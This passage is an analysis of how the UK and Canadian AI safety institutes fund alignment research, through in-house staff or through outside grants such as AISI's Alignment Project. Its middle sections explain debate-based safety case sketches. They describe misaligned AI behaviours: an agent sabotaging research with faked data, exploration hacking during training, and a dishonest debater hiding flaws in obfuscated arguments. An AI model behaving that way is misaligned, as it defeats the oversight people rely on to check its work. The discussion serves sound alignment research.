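# Funding outside alignment research versus doing it in-house at government AI institutes

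## Two ways for a government institute to obtain alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, including when people can no longer check everything the systems do. AI companies, universities and nonprofits do most of it. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. An institute that wants progress on alignment can hire researchers or pay researchers who work elsewhere. Britain has done both through a single institute. Canada has committed more than half of its institute's first budget to an outside research organisation, which chooses and funds projects.

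Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and judge what it has learned from how it behaves. This works tolerably well while a person can check the output. When the output is a long proof or a large body of code, training may end up rewarding work that only looks right. A UK government press release of July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, sums up the aim of alignment research as making AI "behave as designed". *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that the institute knows of no reliable way to prevent a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. AISI therefore asks how developers could keep such a system from attempting harm at all.

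One example from the agenda is a scheme called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side is easier to defend. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. AISI's researchers are optimistic about finding a way round this, perhaps under strict assumptions that they would then have to relax. The problem calls for mathematicians as much as programmers, and nobody can promise a solution by a given date.

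Testing measures what a finished model can do. At the time of the agenda, AISI had more than 80 automated tests of cyber-attack skills and a set of 50 tasks relevant to whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Alignment research instead looks for ways to build systems that will behave well, including systems far more capable than today's, and a good test score doesn't show how to do that.

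There is an obvious case for having government staff test models before release, because the testing depends on access that companies grant to a government, and some of it touches on national security. But much alignment research is theoretical, or needs only a model that anyone can download and some computing time. University researchers can do that work about as well as government staff, perhaps better.

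### The British and Canadian institutes

The UK government established the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to DSIT's ministers, who answer to Parliament. It has also had direct links to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when Leung left both full-time roles to become AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*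 (2026).

AISI is large for a government AI institute. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026), it had more than 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT gave the institute £66 million in its research allocations for 2025/26. In October 2026, the Chancellor announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

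Alignment is one of eleven research areas in the agenda of the AI Security Institute (AISI), alongside subjects such as criminal misuse and AI's influence on people's opinions. AISI's Alignment Team did in-house alignment research and also ran the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside teams. Several of the team's members left during 2026 to found a nonprofit. AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. This sum does not all come from the £66 million, because other governments, companies and philanthropies also back the Alignment Project.

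Canada set up a much smaller institute a year later. The minister of innovation launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). An American body has the same initials, CAISI, so the full name is clearer. The institute is part of a ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and answers to the minister there who is responsible for AI.

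Its structure is unlike AISI's. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for a minister facing questions in Parliament, describes a dedicated office that leads on policy coordination and international engagement, and gives no staff number for it. Two other organisations handle most of the research:

- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research organisation, runs a programme of projects that investigators propose.
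- The National Research Council, the federal government's own research body, carries out projects that the government directs. The note counts 13 of these, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists CIFAR's share as a C$27 million agreement running from 8 November 2024, four days before the institute's launch, to 31 March 2029. That is 54% of the institute's initial budget. The department's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched on 4 June 2026, earmarks another C$50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, conduct technical research and evaluate AI models.

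The Canadian institute's first budget comes to about £5.5 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's. This uses the exchange rate implied by the Government of Canada (2025), which converted the £15.9 million for Britain's Alignment Project to C$29 million when it announced that the institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR. Canada could not afford a research staff the size of Britain's, but it already had a strong body of academic AI researchers to pay. Each government's choice of route therefore depended at least partly on the resources it had, so the difference does not show that the two governments disagreed about which route is better.

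### Employment, grants and contracts

In-house research is work that an institute's own employees do under its direction. A grant is money for an outside team to carry out a project that the team proposed. The team and the funder agree on conditions, and the funder stays out of the daily work. A contract is a purchase in which the institute specifies what it wants and a supplier agrees to deliver it for a price.

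The usual terms look like this, though any particular agreement can depart from them.

| | In-house research | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The institute, which can change it at any time | The team proposes; the funder selects, and may set themes beforehand | The institute, in a specification it writes before work starts |
| Who employs the researcher? | The institute or its parent ministry | A university, nonprofit or company | The supplier |
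| Who owns the result? | Normally the state | Normally the team or its employer, sometimes with a duty to publish | Whoever the contract names; the buyer often gets ownership or a licence |
| Who can stop the work? | The institute, by moving its staff to something else | The funder can withhold further money on agreed grounds; the team can carry on if it finds other support | Either side, on the terms in the contract |

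For alignment research, the practical choice is mostly between salaries and grants, because a contract requires the institute to describe what it is buying in advance. That is easy enough for a set of test questions or a piece of software, but nobody can write a delivery specification for a proof that may not exist. An institute could still contract for a researcher's time and leave the outcome open, but the researcher would then be close to temporary staff.

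Real arrangements are messier than the table. Canada pays CIFAR through a contribution agreement, which in Canadian federal practice is similar to a grant but has stricter requirements to account for the money. The public register lists the results the government expects (scientific knowledge, trained people, collaboration between institutions, "AI Safety knowledge resources" for policy makers) but no research projects. CIFAR decides on those, so there is a second funder between the ministry and the researcher. The register also doesn't include who owns the findings or who could end the work early, which are two of the four questions in the table.

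The National Research Council's projects are hard to classify for the opposite reason. They count as in-house research for the state, because public employees do the work and the government sets the direction. But the researchers belong to a different organisation from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which deals with them through a memorandum of understanding. The institute promises on its web page to draw on "in-house expertise" as well as the wider research community, and much of that expertise is at the council. What the institute's own staff learn from these projects depends on how closely they work with the council's researchers.

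### What a government may want from its money

A government paying for alignment research can mean several things by "progress." Four aims matter most, and the two routes do not serve them equally.

The most obvious benefit a government can get from alignment research is results, such as methods, proofs or experiments that help make AI systems safer. A government that wanted only results would have little reason to care who employed the researchers. An AI developer in California can use a published finding just as well whether its author worked in Whitehall or at a university. The government would care about how many good people its money supported and how well they worked.

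In-house research also gives an institute more agenda control, the power to decide which questions people study and to change them during the work. AISI's staff write that they have adjusted their research programme as AI capabilities, risks and government priorities shifted. A manager can redirect an employee within a week, but a grant holder is harder to redirect because they have an accepted proposal and often junior researchers hired to carry it out. The value of this control depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. AISI's alignment work began with a bet on mathematical guarantees of honesty, and its researchers said they expected to broaden it as they found promising alternatives. If a bet like that is wrong, a staff all working on it will lose more time than a dozen independent teams pursuing different ideas.

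A government may also want its own understanding of alignment. The first of three routes to impact in AISI's agenda is "state awareness", which means getting research findings to policymakers, and the Canadian agreement with CIFAR has a similar aim. Outside teams can write reports for officials, but reports may not be enough. An official judging a company's claim that its new system is safe will want a same-day answer from someone who has used the relevant method and knows where it fails. A grant pays for an outside researcher to gain that experience but does not put them on the government's staff.

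The last aim is speed, meaning a short time between deciding to spend and getting a finding someone can use. At the launch of the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in the UK government announcement that progress was "not happening fast enough" for the pace of AI development. Grants can set many teams to work at once, but choosing the teams takes a while. The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 and announced its first 60 awards in February 2026. In Canada, the first ten projects under the CIFAR programme, dated to June 2025 by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also came about seven months after the institute's launch. Hiring takes time too, and new employees rarely produce much in their first few months. The time needed to award grants should therefore be compared with the time needed to assemble a working in-house team, and an institute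 that already has one starts well ahead.

These aims compete for the same money. An excellent paper by a grant holder is a research result, but it adds to the government's understanding only if someone in government can understand it. A confidential briefing from a staff researcher may inform a minister well while giving other researchers nothing to build on. The later sections compare both routes on these four aims. How much weight each aim deserves is a political choice, and neither government has published a ranking.

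### Chronology

- **November 2023:** The UK government establishes AISI as the AI Safety Institute.
- **12 November 2024:** Canada launches the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years.
- **February 2025:** The UK government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **30 July 2025:** AISI launches the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from an international coalition.
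- **February 2026:** The Alignment Project announces its first 60 awards.
- **4 June 2026:** Canada's national AI strategy commits a further C$50 million to the Canadian institute.
- **24 October 2026:** HM Treasury announces an additional £120 million for AISI.
- **By December 2026:** Several members of AISI's Alignment Team have left to found a nonprofit.

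## Dividing alignment into problems that outside teams can take on

In May 2025, UK AISI published a research agenda for its new Alignment Team. Many of the people whose help the team wanted had never worked on alignment. They included game theorists, cognitive scientists and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. The agenda gave more detail on how the team planned to involve them than the institute's wider research agenda did.

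The team would start from a promising proposal for aligning AI and write out the whole argument that the resulting system is safe. It would mark every step that nobody could yet support and restate as many of those gaps as it could as ordinary problems in existing fields. Then it would find specialists in those fields and fund them to work on many of the problems at once.

Grants suit this plan better than salaries. An expert in circuit complexity might spend a productive year on one bound in one proof, but a government institute has no obvious use for that person afterwards, and a professor is unlikely to give up a university post for a single problem. The team thought the problems it already knew of could occupy ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment, probably far more than AISI could hire. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's plans, Pfau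 spoke of funding "as many shots on these subproblems as possible". In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) looked for people on a chat forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Safety case sketches

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers write them in safety-critical industries, and several AI companies have committed to writing them, or something close, for future models. An alignment safety case has to show that an AI system won't set out to cause serious harm even though it could. Nobody can write a convincing one yet. A safety case sketch outlines the same argument but leaves the unproven steps open.

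*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case as a diagram. The claim at the top is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. It splits into smaller claims, which split again until each rests on a piece of evidence, such as a proof or a test result. Where the researchers had no evidence, they left the box blank. These blanks are the useful part for a funder, since each is a candidate for a grant.

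*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety engineers don't use safety cases this way. They use the case throughout a system's life to shape how people deal with its hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to treat it as a justification that a developer produces once the system exists. The objection is fair for a document meant to license a real deployment. It applies less to a sketch meant to find research questions, but part of it still holds. If nobody thought to put a hazard in the diagram, it has no blank box that an outside team could apply for a grant to fill.

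### The debate game and its four claims

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The agent might sabotage the research by faking data or slipping false claims into the paper. The company tries to prevent this by training the agent through debate.

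After each debate, training rewards the side the judge prefers. The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human judgement, because people could not judge enough debates themselves. The debaters pick one disputed point, then one disputed point within that, and so on until what remains is small enough to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large software change, and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step that relies on an outside library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A human can look up the version number in a minute without reading the code.

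Ideally, a debate would explore every argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each branch. That is infeasible, so the hope is that a single well-played path gives the same verdict. One path is informative for the same reason that one game of Go is some evidence of who is the better player. Like strong Go players, strong debaters look ahead and steer towards the points they expect to win.

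A developer who wanted to rely on such training would have to defend four claims:

1. **The system has learned to play the game well.** Training has reached a point where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing its strategy. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded moves so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for ruling this out but no method, and they call it a major gap.
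2. **The game rewards correct answers.** When both sides play well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. This depends on the rules of the debate and on the judges, who may have systematic biases that a clever debater can exploit.
3. **The system stays honest in use.** The company keeps training it through debate while it works, so that its error rate doesn't drift upwards.
4. **The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.** Sabotaging a paper without detection would take many bad actions, and the company resets the datacentre after each run, which makes it hard for the agent to coordinate across runs.

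The last two claims hold only where a few mistakes do little harm. For a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action, a developer would need further arguments that nobody has yet. Even when the stakes are lower, Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques".

### Obfuscated arguments

The second claim has a weakness that complexity theorists are well placed to work on. Suppose an AI debater, Alice, says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits her claim into parts: the number has no factor in this range, none in the next range, and so on. At least one part is false, but to identify it Bob must find a factor, and a widely used encryption system relies on how hard that is. Both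 debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it, so under the older rules Alice gets away with the lie. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up in early experiments as well as in theory.

In prover-estimator debate, a version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice (the prover) still splits the claim, but Bob (the estimator) only gives a probability that each part is true. Alice earns rewards by finding a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90% probability of being true. Whichever part Alice picks, Bob's figure is probably off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw the same way one level down, his figure is probably off by about a hundredth, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

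This requires a condition called stability. Suppose each part of an argument is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means a sturdy argument. For instance, if two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a critic must discredit a quarter of the favourable ones to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because an error in any one step invalidates it.

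In training, the number of debates a developer must run before seeing a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, ignoring constants, that is 64 debates for the drug question and a million for the proof. Instability also means Alice may lose with a true argument, so the method rejects some correct answers. This doesn't make the method unsafe, because Bob can still beat a false argument.

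### Gaps that one specialist can take alone

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of problems written for applicants to the Alignment Project, lists ten questions about improving debate. One concerns the size of the computation Bob needs. In the July 2026 version of the theorem, this size includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits a claim. The factor is 512 with three parts and about a billion with ten. The problem is to remove the factor or prove that it can't be removed. A theorist could attempt this with the paper and a pencil, without having a view on whether AI is dangerous.

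The gap for learning theorists, who study what training can and can't achieve, is under the first claim. The debate theorems describe what happens once both sides play well, so they guarantee nothing if training gets stuck before then. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* therefore asks whether theory can detect that a model has settled at a local minimum, a point where no small change improves its score but a larger one might. This question is much vaguer than the complexity one, but a specialist can still work on it without designing a debate protocol.

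Theorists have since made real progress on questions of this kind:

- The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error and fixed it, and they appear as authors on the July 2026 version.
- Brown-Cohen and colleagues could prove only that the method works on average, and they suspected that this limitation was unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case, for the same class of stable problems.
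- *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which the Alignment Project supported, drops the second debater. It gives conditions under which a weak checker can verify the work of one powerful, untrusted system.

So a specialist can take one piece of this problem and finish it. The Alignment Team wrote that most of its questions were "parallelizable and modular", meaning that they don't depend on progress elsewhere and that a researcher can understand them without knowing the whole safety case.

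The complexity list only narrowly supports this. By a rough count, six of its ten debate questions need only the existing theory and mathematical skill. Of the other four, two also involve how arguments in ordinary language go wrong, one involves models that hold back during training, and one involves human bias. The team also admitted that many problems in its agenda were not yet concrete enough to work on.

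One reader of the agenda doubted that some of its ideas would ever be defined precisely. The reader asked in a comment which errors would not count as "systematic human error" if the description were detailed enough. Defining some ideas may become as large a problem as alignment itself, in which case researchers can't define them first and apply them later. A reply from the team's side proposed narrowing this one by assuming that the judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, and designing the debate to report uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer. This turns a vague worry into a mathematical problem, but somebody else has to test the assumption about people.

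### When one result depends on another

The correction to the stability theorem also shows how modularity can fail. Another question on AISI's list is what kinds of independent evidence would make an argument stable. Anyone who had spent a year on it before the correction would have been using the old definition. Their work might not have survived the change, so its value depended on a discovery in someone else's project.

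Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that realistic arguments meet the stability condition, so they left that part of their argument open. *How to Avoid Debate* similarly leaves open which real oversight tasks satisfy its robustness assumption. It also assumes that the checker has a full description of the computation, even if it is too weak to carry it out. Dropping that assumption would bring the theory closer to the case that matters most, where people can't do the task they are training the AI to do. A mathematician can prove a theorem on either subject, but only experiments can show whether it applies to anything a company would build.

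Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such an experiment at Harvard. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The training didn't work. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, which showed why learning was hard. Guan and Hou say the failures reinforced one another. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, the noise degraded the estimator's training, and a poor estimator gave the prover little to learn from.

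They correctly say that this does not refute the theory. They also say that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but that is hard to accept when the models were too weak to break down a question sensibly. Still, the chain of failures they describe crosses the boundaries between AISI's disciplines, so separate teams working on the judge, the estimator and the prover could each improve their part without finding out whether training the whole system works.

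The departing members of the Alignment Team helped to launch their nonprofit in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It became Resolution two weeks later because another new company was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Its launch post seems at first to retract the 2025 agenda, because Resolution's founders expect different lines of research to interact and want the researchers in one organisation, talking often. They argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, "we get very few cycles", which would mean six exchanges over three years.

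One of their examples comes from the debate sketch. They write that a debate game may have safe outcomes when both sides play perfectly, and still be useless if practical training never produces perfect play. The sketch's second claim, that perfect play leads to safe outcomes, is therefore of little use without its first, that training produces such play.

The two texts mostly address different problems. The agenda covers questions already stated within one proposal, while the launch post covers whole research programmes and the discovery of questions that nobody has stated yet. A theorist working alone can shrink Bob's computation, but is much less likely to notice that a result from learning theory makes the computation irrelevant. The agenda concedes that links between areas are often hard to spot and that the most useful research depends on what others are doing.

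They disagree about the remedy. In 2025 the team hoped that a good list of problems would let people who never met coordinate most of their work. A year later some of the same people had decided to bring the researchers together in one organisation. Neither text offers data on which approach works better, and both are pitches, one for a fund and the other for an organisation that was hiring and raising money. The founders' main example of productive interaction is the collaboration between the Alignment Team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Because that collaboration began between two separate organisations, it shows that contact helps, but not that everyone must have the same employer.

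The founders point to AI's recent progress in mathematics, including the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and they plan to automate much of their research. They add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the error in the stability theorem was in a definition. If definitions are the hardest part, the self-contained theorems that are easiest to give to an outside specialist are also the easiest to automate. A specialist's grant would then buy more theorems than it did in 2025, but it would be a worse use of money if the specialist only proved the theorems on the list.

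### What the odds imply for a portfolio of grants

An institute's chance of success depends on how the problems fit together. Suppose it funds five projects, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so if the plan needs only one success, it has about an 83% chance of working. If the plan needs all five, the chance is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%.

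The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect of changing the assumptions. In the second row below, closer contact between the teams raises each project's chance of success to 50%. In the third, all five projects rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 60% chance of success if that assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 30%.

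| Assumption | Any one success is enough | The plan needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent projects, 30% each | 83% | 0.2% |
| Closer contact raises each to 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 30% each, with one shared assumption | 49% | 4% |

Closer contact makes success about thirteen times as likely when a plan needs every piece, but it barely helps when one success is enough, because the odds are already good. Resolution's argument for working together is therefore strongest for plans with many necessary parts. Yet its founders describe their own research as a set of separate bets, any one of which might succeed. Contact matters least in that case. They partly answer this by saying that a partial success in one area can fill a gap left by one in another, so each bet has less to achieve on its own.

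UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, in a version published as a post, summarises the recipe for rewarding the right behaviour as debate plus exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. The plan needs all three additions to debate, but there are several ways to attempt each, and only one approach to each has to succeed.

If 15 grants each have the same 30% chance of success and five go to each gap, the chance of closing all three is about 58%. If 13 go to obfuscated arguments and one to each of the others, it falls to 9%. An imbalance like this is a realistic danger because good proposals won't arrive in the right proportions. Complexity theorists can readily see how to approach obfuscated arguments, while hardly anyone knows how to obtain an exploration guarantee. A funder that picks the best applications could therefore end up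 with good projects but almost no chance of a complete argument.

The shared assumption is also a risk. The Alignment Project explained that many of its alignment questions concern debate and similar methods because AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on those. If debate itself doesn't work, five grants to improve it could all fail for the same reason. Pfau answered that most of the gaps would still matter if another oversight method replaced debate. That seems right for exploration hacking, which threatens any method that relies on rewards, but it is less convincing for the size of Bob's computation.

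Grants therefore suit the parts of a plan where people can try many different approaches and only one has to succeed. Someone still has to identify the problems no team has taken on, notice when one team's result undermines another's question, and revise the plan, but a grant to solve one problem doesn't pay for that work.

### Work that needs a developer's models

Some alignment work is hard to give to outside teams, however well a funder defines it. Some projects need reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale developers use for their largest models. Others need full "white-box" access to the newest models, which is the ability to inspect and alter their internal workings.

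The debate sketch depends on both in places. A developer would have to train its own frontier model through debate and keep training it while it is in use. Buhl and colleagues also strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will require new white-box techniques. An outside team can develop such a technique on a small open model, but someone with access to the system people are worried about must test whether it works there.

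Even modest experiments are expensive. Guan and Hou needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to run 120 rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by the standards of a leading company. Access to models can be another obstacle. Resolution's founders expect developers to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. A university group with a single grant can't spread the cost of that security over many projects as a large organisation can. In some cases the company may not be free to decide who gets access.

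This doesn't automatically favour in-house research at a government institute, because AISI's staff, like university mathematicians, can't train a frontier model themselves. They may get better access to models through the institute's agreements with companies, but that helps much more with studying existing models than with testing new ways to train them.

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 believing that most of the safety work worth doing fitted better inside a developer, and saw the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 shortly before leaving AISI, Irving calls that view "a bad take". Irving accepts that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, but says that people who work there easily come to believe it is the research that matters. Irving attributes this partly to culture and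 groupthink, and thinks that companies' safety teams have consequently stuck to a narrow set of strategies that may not be enough.

Irving doesn't say how large the slice is, and had some reason to find independent research promising because Irving was about to start an independent research organisation. Still, the recent theoretical results support the new view. University researchers corrected the central theorem about prover-estimator debate without needing access to a frontier model. But Irving's change of mind doesn't settle how a government should spend the money, because Irving counts AISI itself as an independent research organisation. The argument that more work can happen outside the companies is therefore as much a reason to hire staff at AISI as to fund grants.

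## How the Alignment Project chose and paid outside teams

In July 2025 AISI offered, through the Alignment Project, to pay for outside research, such as a complexity theorist's work on shrinking Bob's computation. Before receiving any money, applicants had to pitch their idea in 500 words, revise it with an alignment researcher, get approval from a panel and a board, and sign a funding agreement with the government or one of its partners.

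### AISI's first two grant schemes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research on protecting hospitals, banks, transport and other systems that were starting to rely on AI. The call ran for six weeks and closed on 26 November 2024, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland. AISI left most of the judging to two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. Each project received up to £200,000.

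The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits working on AI security. AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, one of its own experts, who helped with the proposal for about two weeks. In *Grants*, UK AISI also asked for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

The Alignment Project kept the Research Sponsor and made the largest normal award five times bigger, but its published criteria don't include the requirement that applicants need the grant to do the work. This is a little odd, because a grant to a professor who would have done the work anyway buys very little. But any applicant can claim to need the money, and a reviewer can rarely check.

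### From a short pitch to a full proposal

Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Researchers anywhere could apply from a university, a nonprofit or a company. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its answers to applicants, that it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could manage the money for them.

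AISI checked each host's legal registration and finances, and looked for signs of fraud. Under British subsidy rules, organisations that sold goods or services might also be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support over three financial years.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first form to 500 words for the problem statement, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of past work. In the 500-word problem statement, the theorist would have had to explain what Bob's computation is, why its size matters for AI safety, how to reduce it, and what was new about the approach.

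Reviewers judged the form on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** The research had to serve the fund's objectives and address a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility:** The plan needed clear methods and expected outcomes, and had to be realistic for the time and money.
- **Innovation:** The work had to go beyond "incremental improvements".
- **Actionability:** The project needed tangible outputs and a way for other people to use them.
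- **Capacity:** The team needed the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget.

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so strength on one couldn't make up for failure on another. That is a sensible way to avoid bad grants, but it makes work on some of the problems AISI most wanted people to solve harder to fund. For example, removing one factor from a bound is feasible but might look incremental. A method for ruling out exploration hacking would be a breakthrough, but nobody can say with much confidence how to find one in a year. Reviewers could read the criteria generously, and AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term results.

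The criteria also apply to each proposal separately, so they don't prevent the funded projects from concentrating on some problems and leaving a gap in the safety case unaddressed. The people making the final choice may have corrected for this, but the published rules didn't require them to.

### What the Research Sponsor did

AISI planned for the Research Sponsors to read the eligible first-stage forms themselves. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks, from 17 September to 15 October, to write a full proposal with a project plan and a detailed budget. Each worked with a sponsor whose field matched the proposal. The sponsor could narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks, adjust the budget to fit the research, and check the final draft before submission.

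For someone new to alignment, advice from AISI's staff may have been worth as much as some of the money. A theorist can't learn from a public list of problems which definitions are shaky, or that another group is about to make a question irrelevant, but a member of AISI's staff who works on debate might know both. The arrangement also let AISI invite people with no background in alignment, such as mathematicians and economists, because its staff could supply the context they lacked. AISI wouldn't pay for training because it expected teams to have the skills already.

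The sponsor then had no vote. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, which UK AISI said was "to avoid advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. Sponsors also weren't allowed to tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. When AISI announced the awards, it referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which are probably the same two steps under different names.

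### Where applicants lost

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The table compares these figures with those for the Systemic Safety Grants. AISI gave only minimum figures for applications, so the percentages based on them are slightly too high.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
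|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27% of applications) | 101 (13% of applications) |
| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | 7% | 7.5% |

The overall odds were almost the same, but the Alignment Project did far more of its selection at the first stage. It rejected about 700 applicants there and only 41 at the second stage, so roughly 94% of rejections came before the independent panel saw the applications. The panel protected the final choice from a sponsor's enthusiasm, but it couldn't rescue a good idea that a sponsor had turned down after reading a page or two. Some of the 700 will have failed the eligibility check rather than been turned down by a sponsor, but AISI's figures don't separate the two groups.

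AISI also planned a fast first reading, with the shortlist announced a week after the deadline. At 15 minutes per form, 800 forms take 200 hours, or a full week for five people. That is possible, especially if the sponsors had started on the early arrivals, but 15 minutes isn't long to judge a proof strategy from a field the reader may not know. The Systemic Safety Grants had 150 outside reviewers for fewer than half as many applications. AISI's own staff presumably knew more about alignment than a typical outside reviewer, and relying on them may well have been the better choice for a fund built around specific open problems, but it made the shortlist depend heavily on the judgement of a small group.

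The success rate at the second stage depended on how much money the fund had as well as on the quality of the proposals. OpenAI joined the fund in February 2026 with $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would increase the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support in the current round. If the 60 projects shared £27 million, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of them. Without it, about 48% of shortlisted applicants might have succeeded, instead of 59%.

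Applicants came from 42 countries and the winning teams from eight. AISI published no explanation for the difference, which could reflect where experienced researchers work, which teams each funder could pay, or the small number of awards.

One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from scoring applications, and its rules required reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. There is no evidence here of anything improper, but alignment is a small field, and a fund that recruits its best-known people as advisers will often receive applications from their organisations.

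### The planned timetable and the actual one

AISI planned to move quickly and tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025, 14 to 16 weeks after the launch. Successful teams would sign their agreements within a week or two and hold a first meeting within two weeks of signing. On this schedule, projects would have started between late November and mid-December.

Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, at the end of an international AI summit in India. That was 29 weeks after the launch and three months after the last planned date for a decision. Some teams may have heard privately before then, so the panel itself may not have run three months late. AISI gave no reason for the gap. It may have received more applications than it expected, it was also bringing in six new backers, and the government may have waited to announce the awards at the summit.

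Nearly seven months passed between the opening of the call and the announcement, which was longer than the four to six months of research that AISI advised teams it paid directly to plan for. A researcher who had an idea in July could have finished a six-month project by February if someone had paid for it at the start. Selection at this scale makes more sense for longer grants, because more research then follows the same delay.

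### One application, many funders
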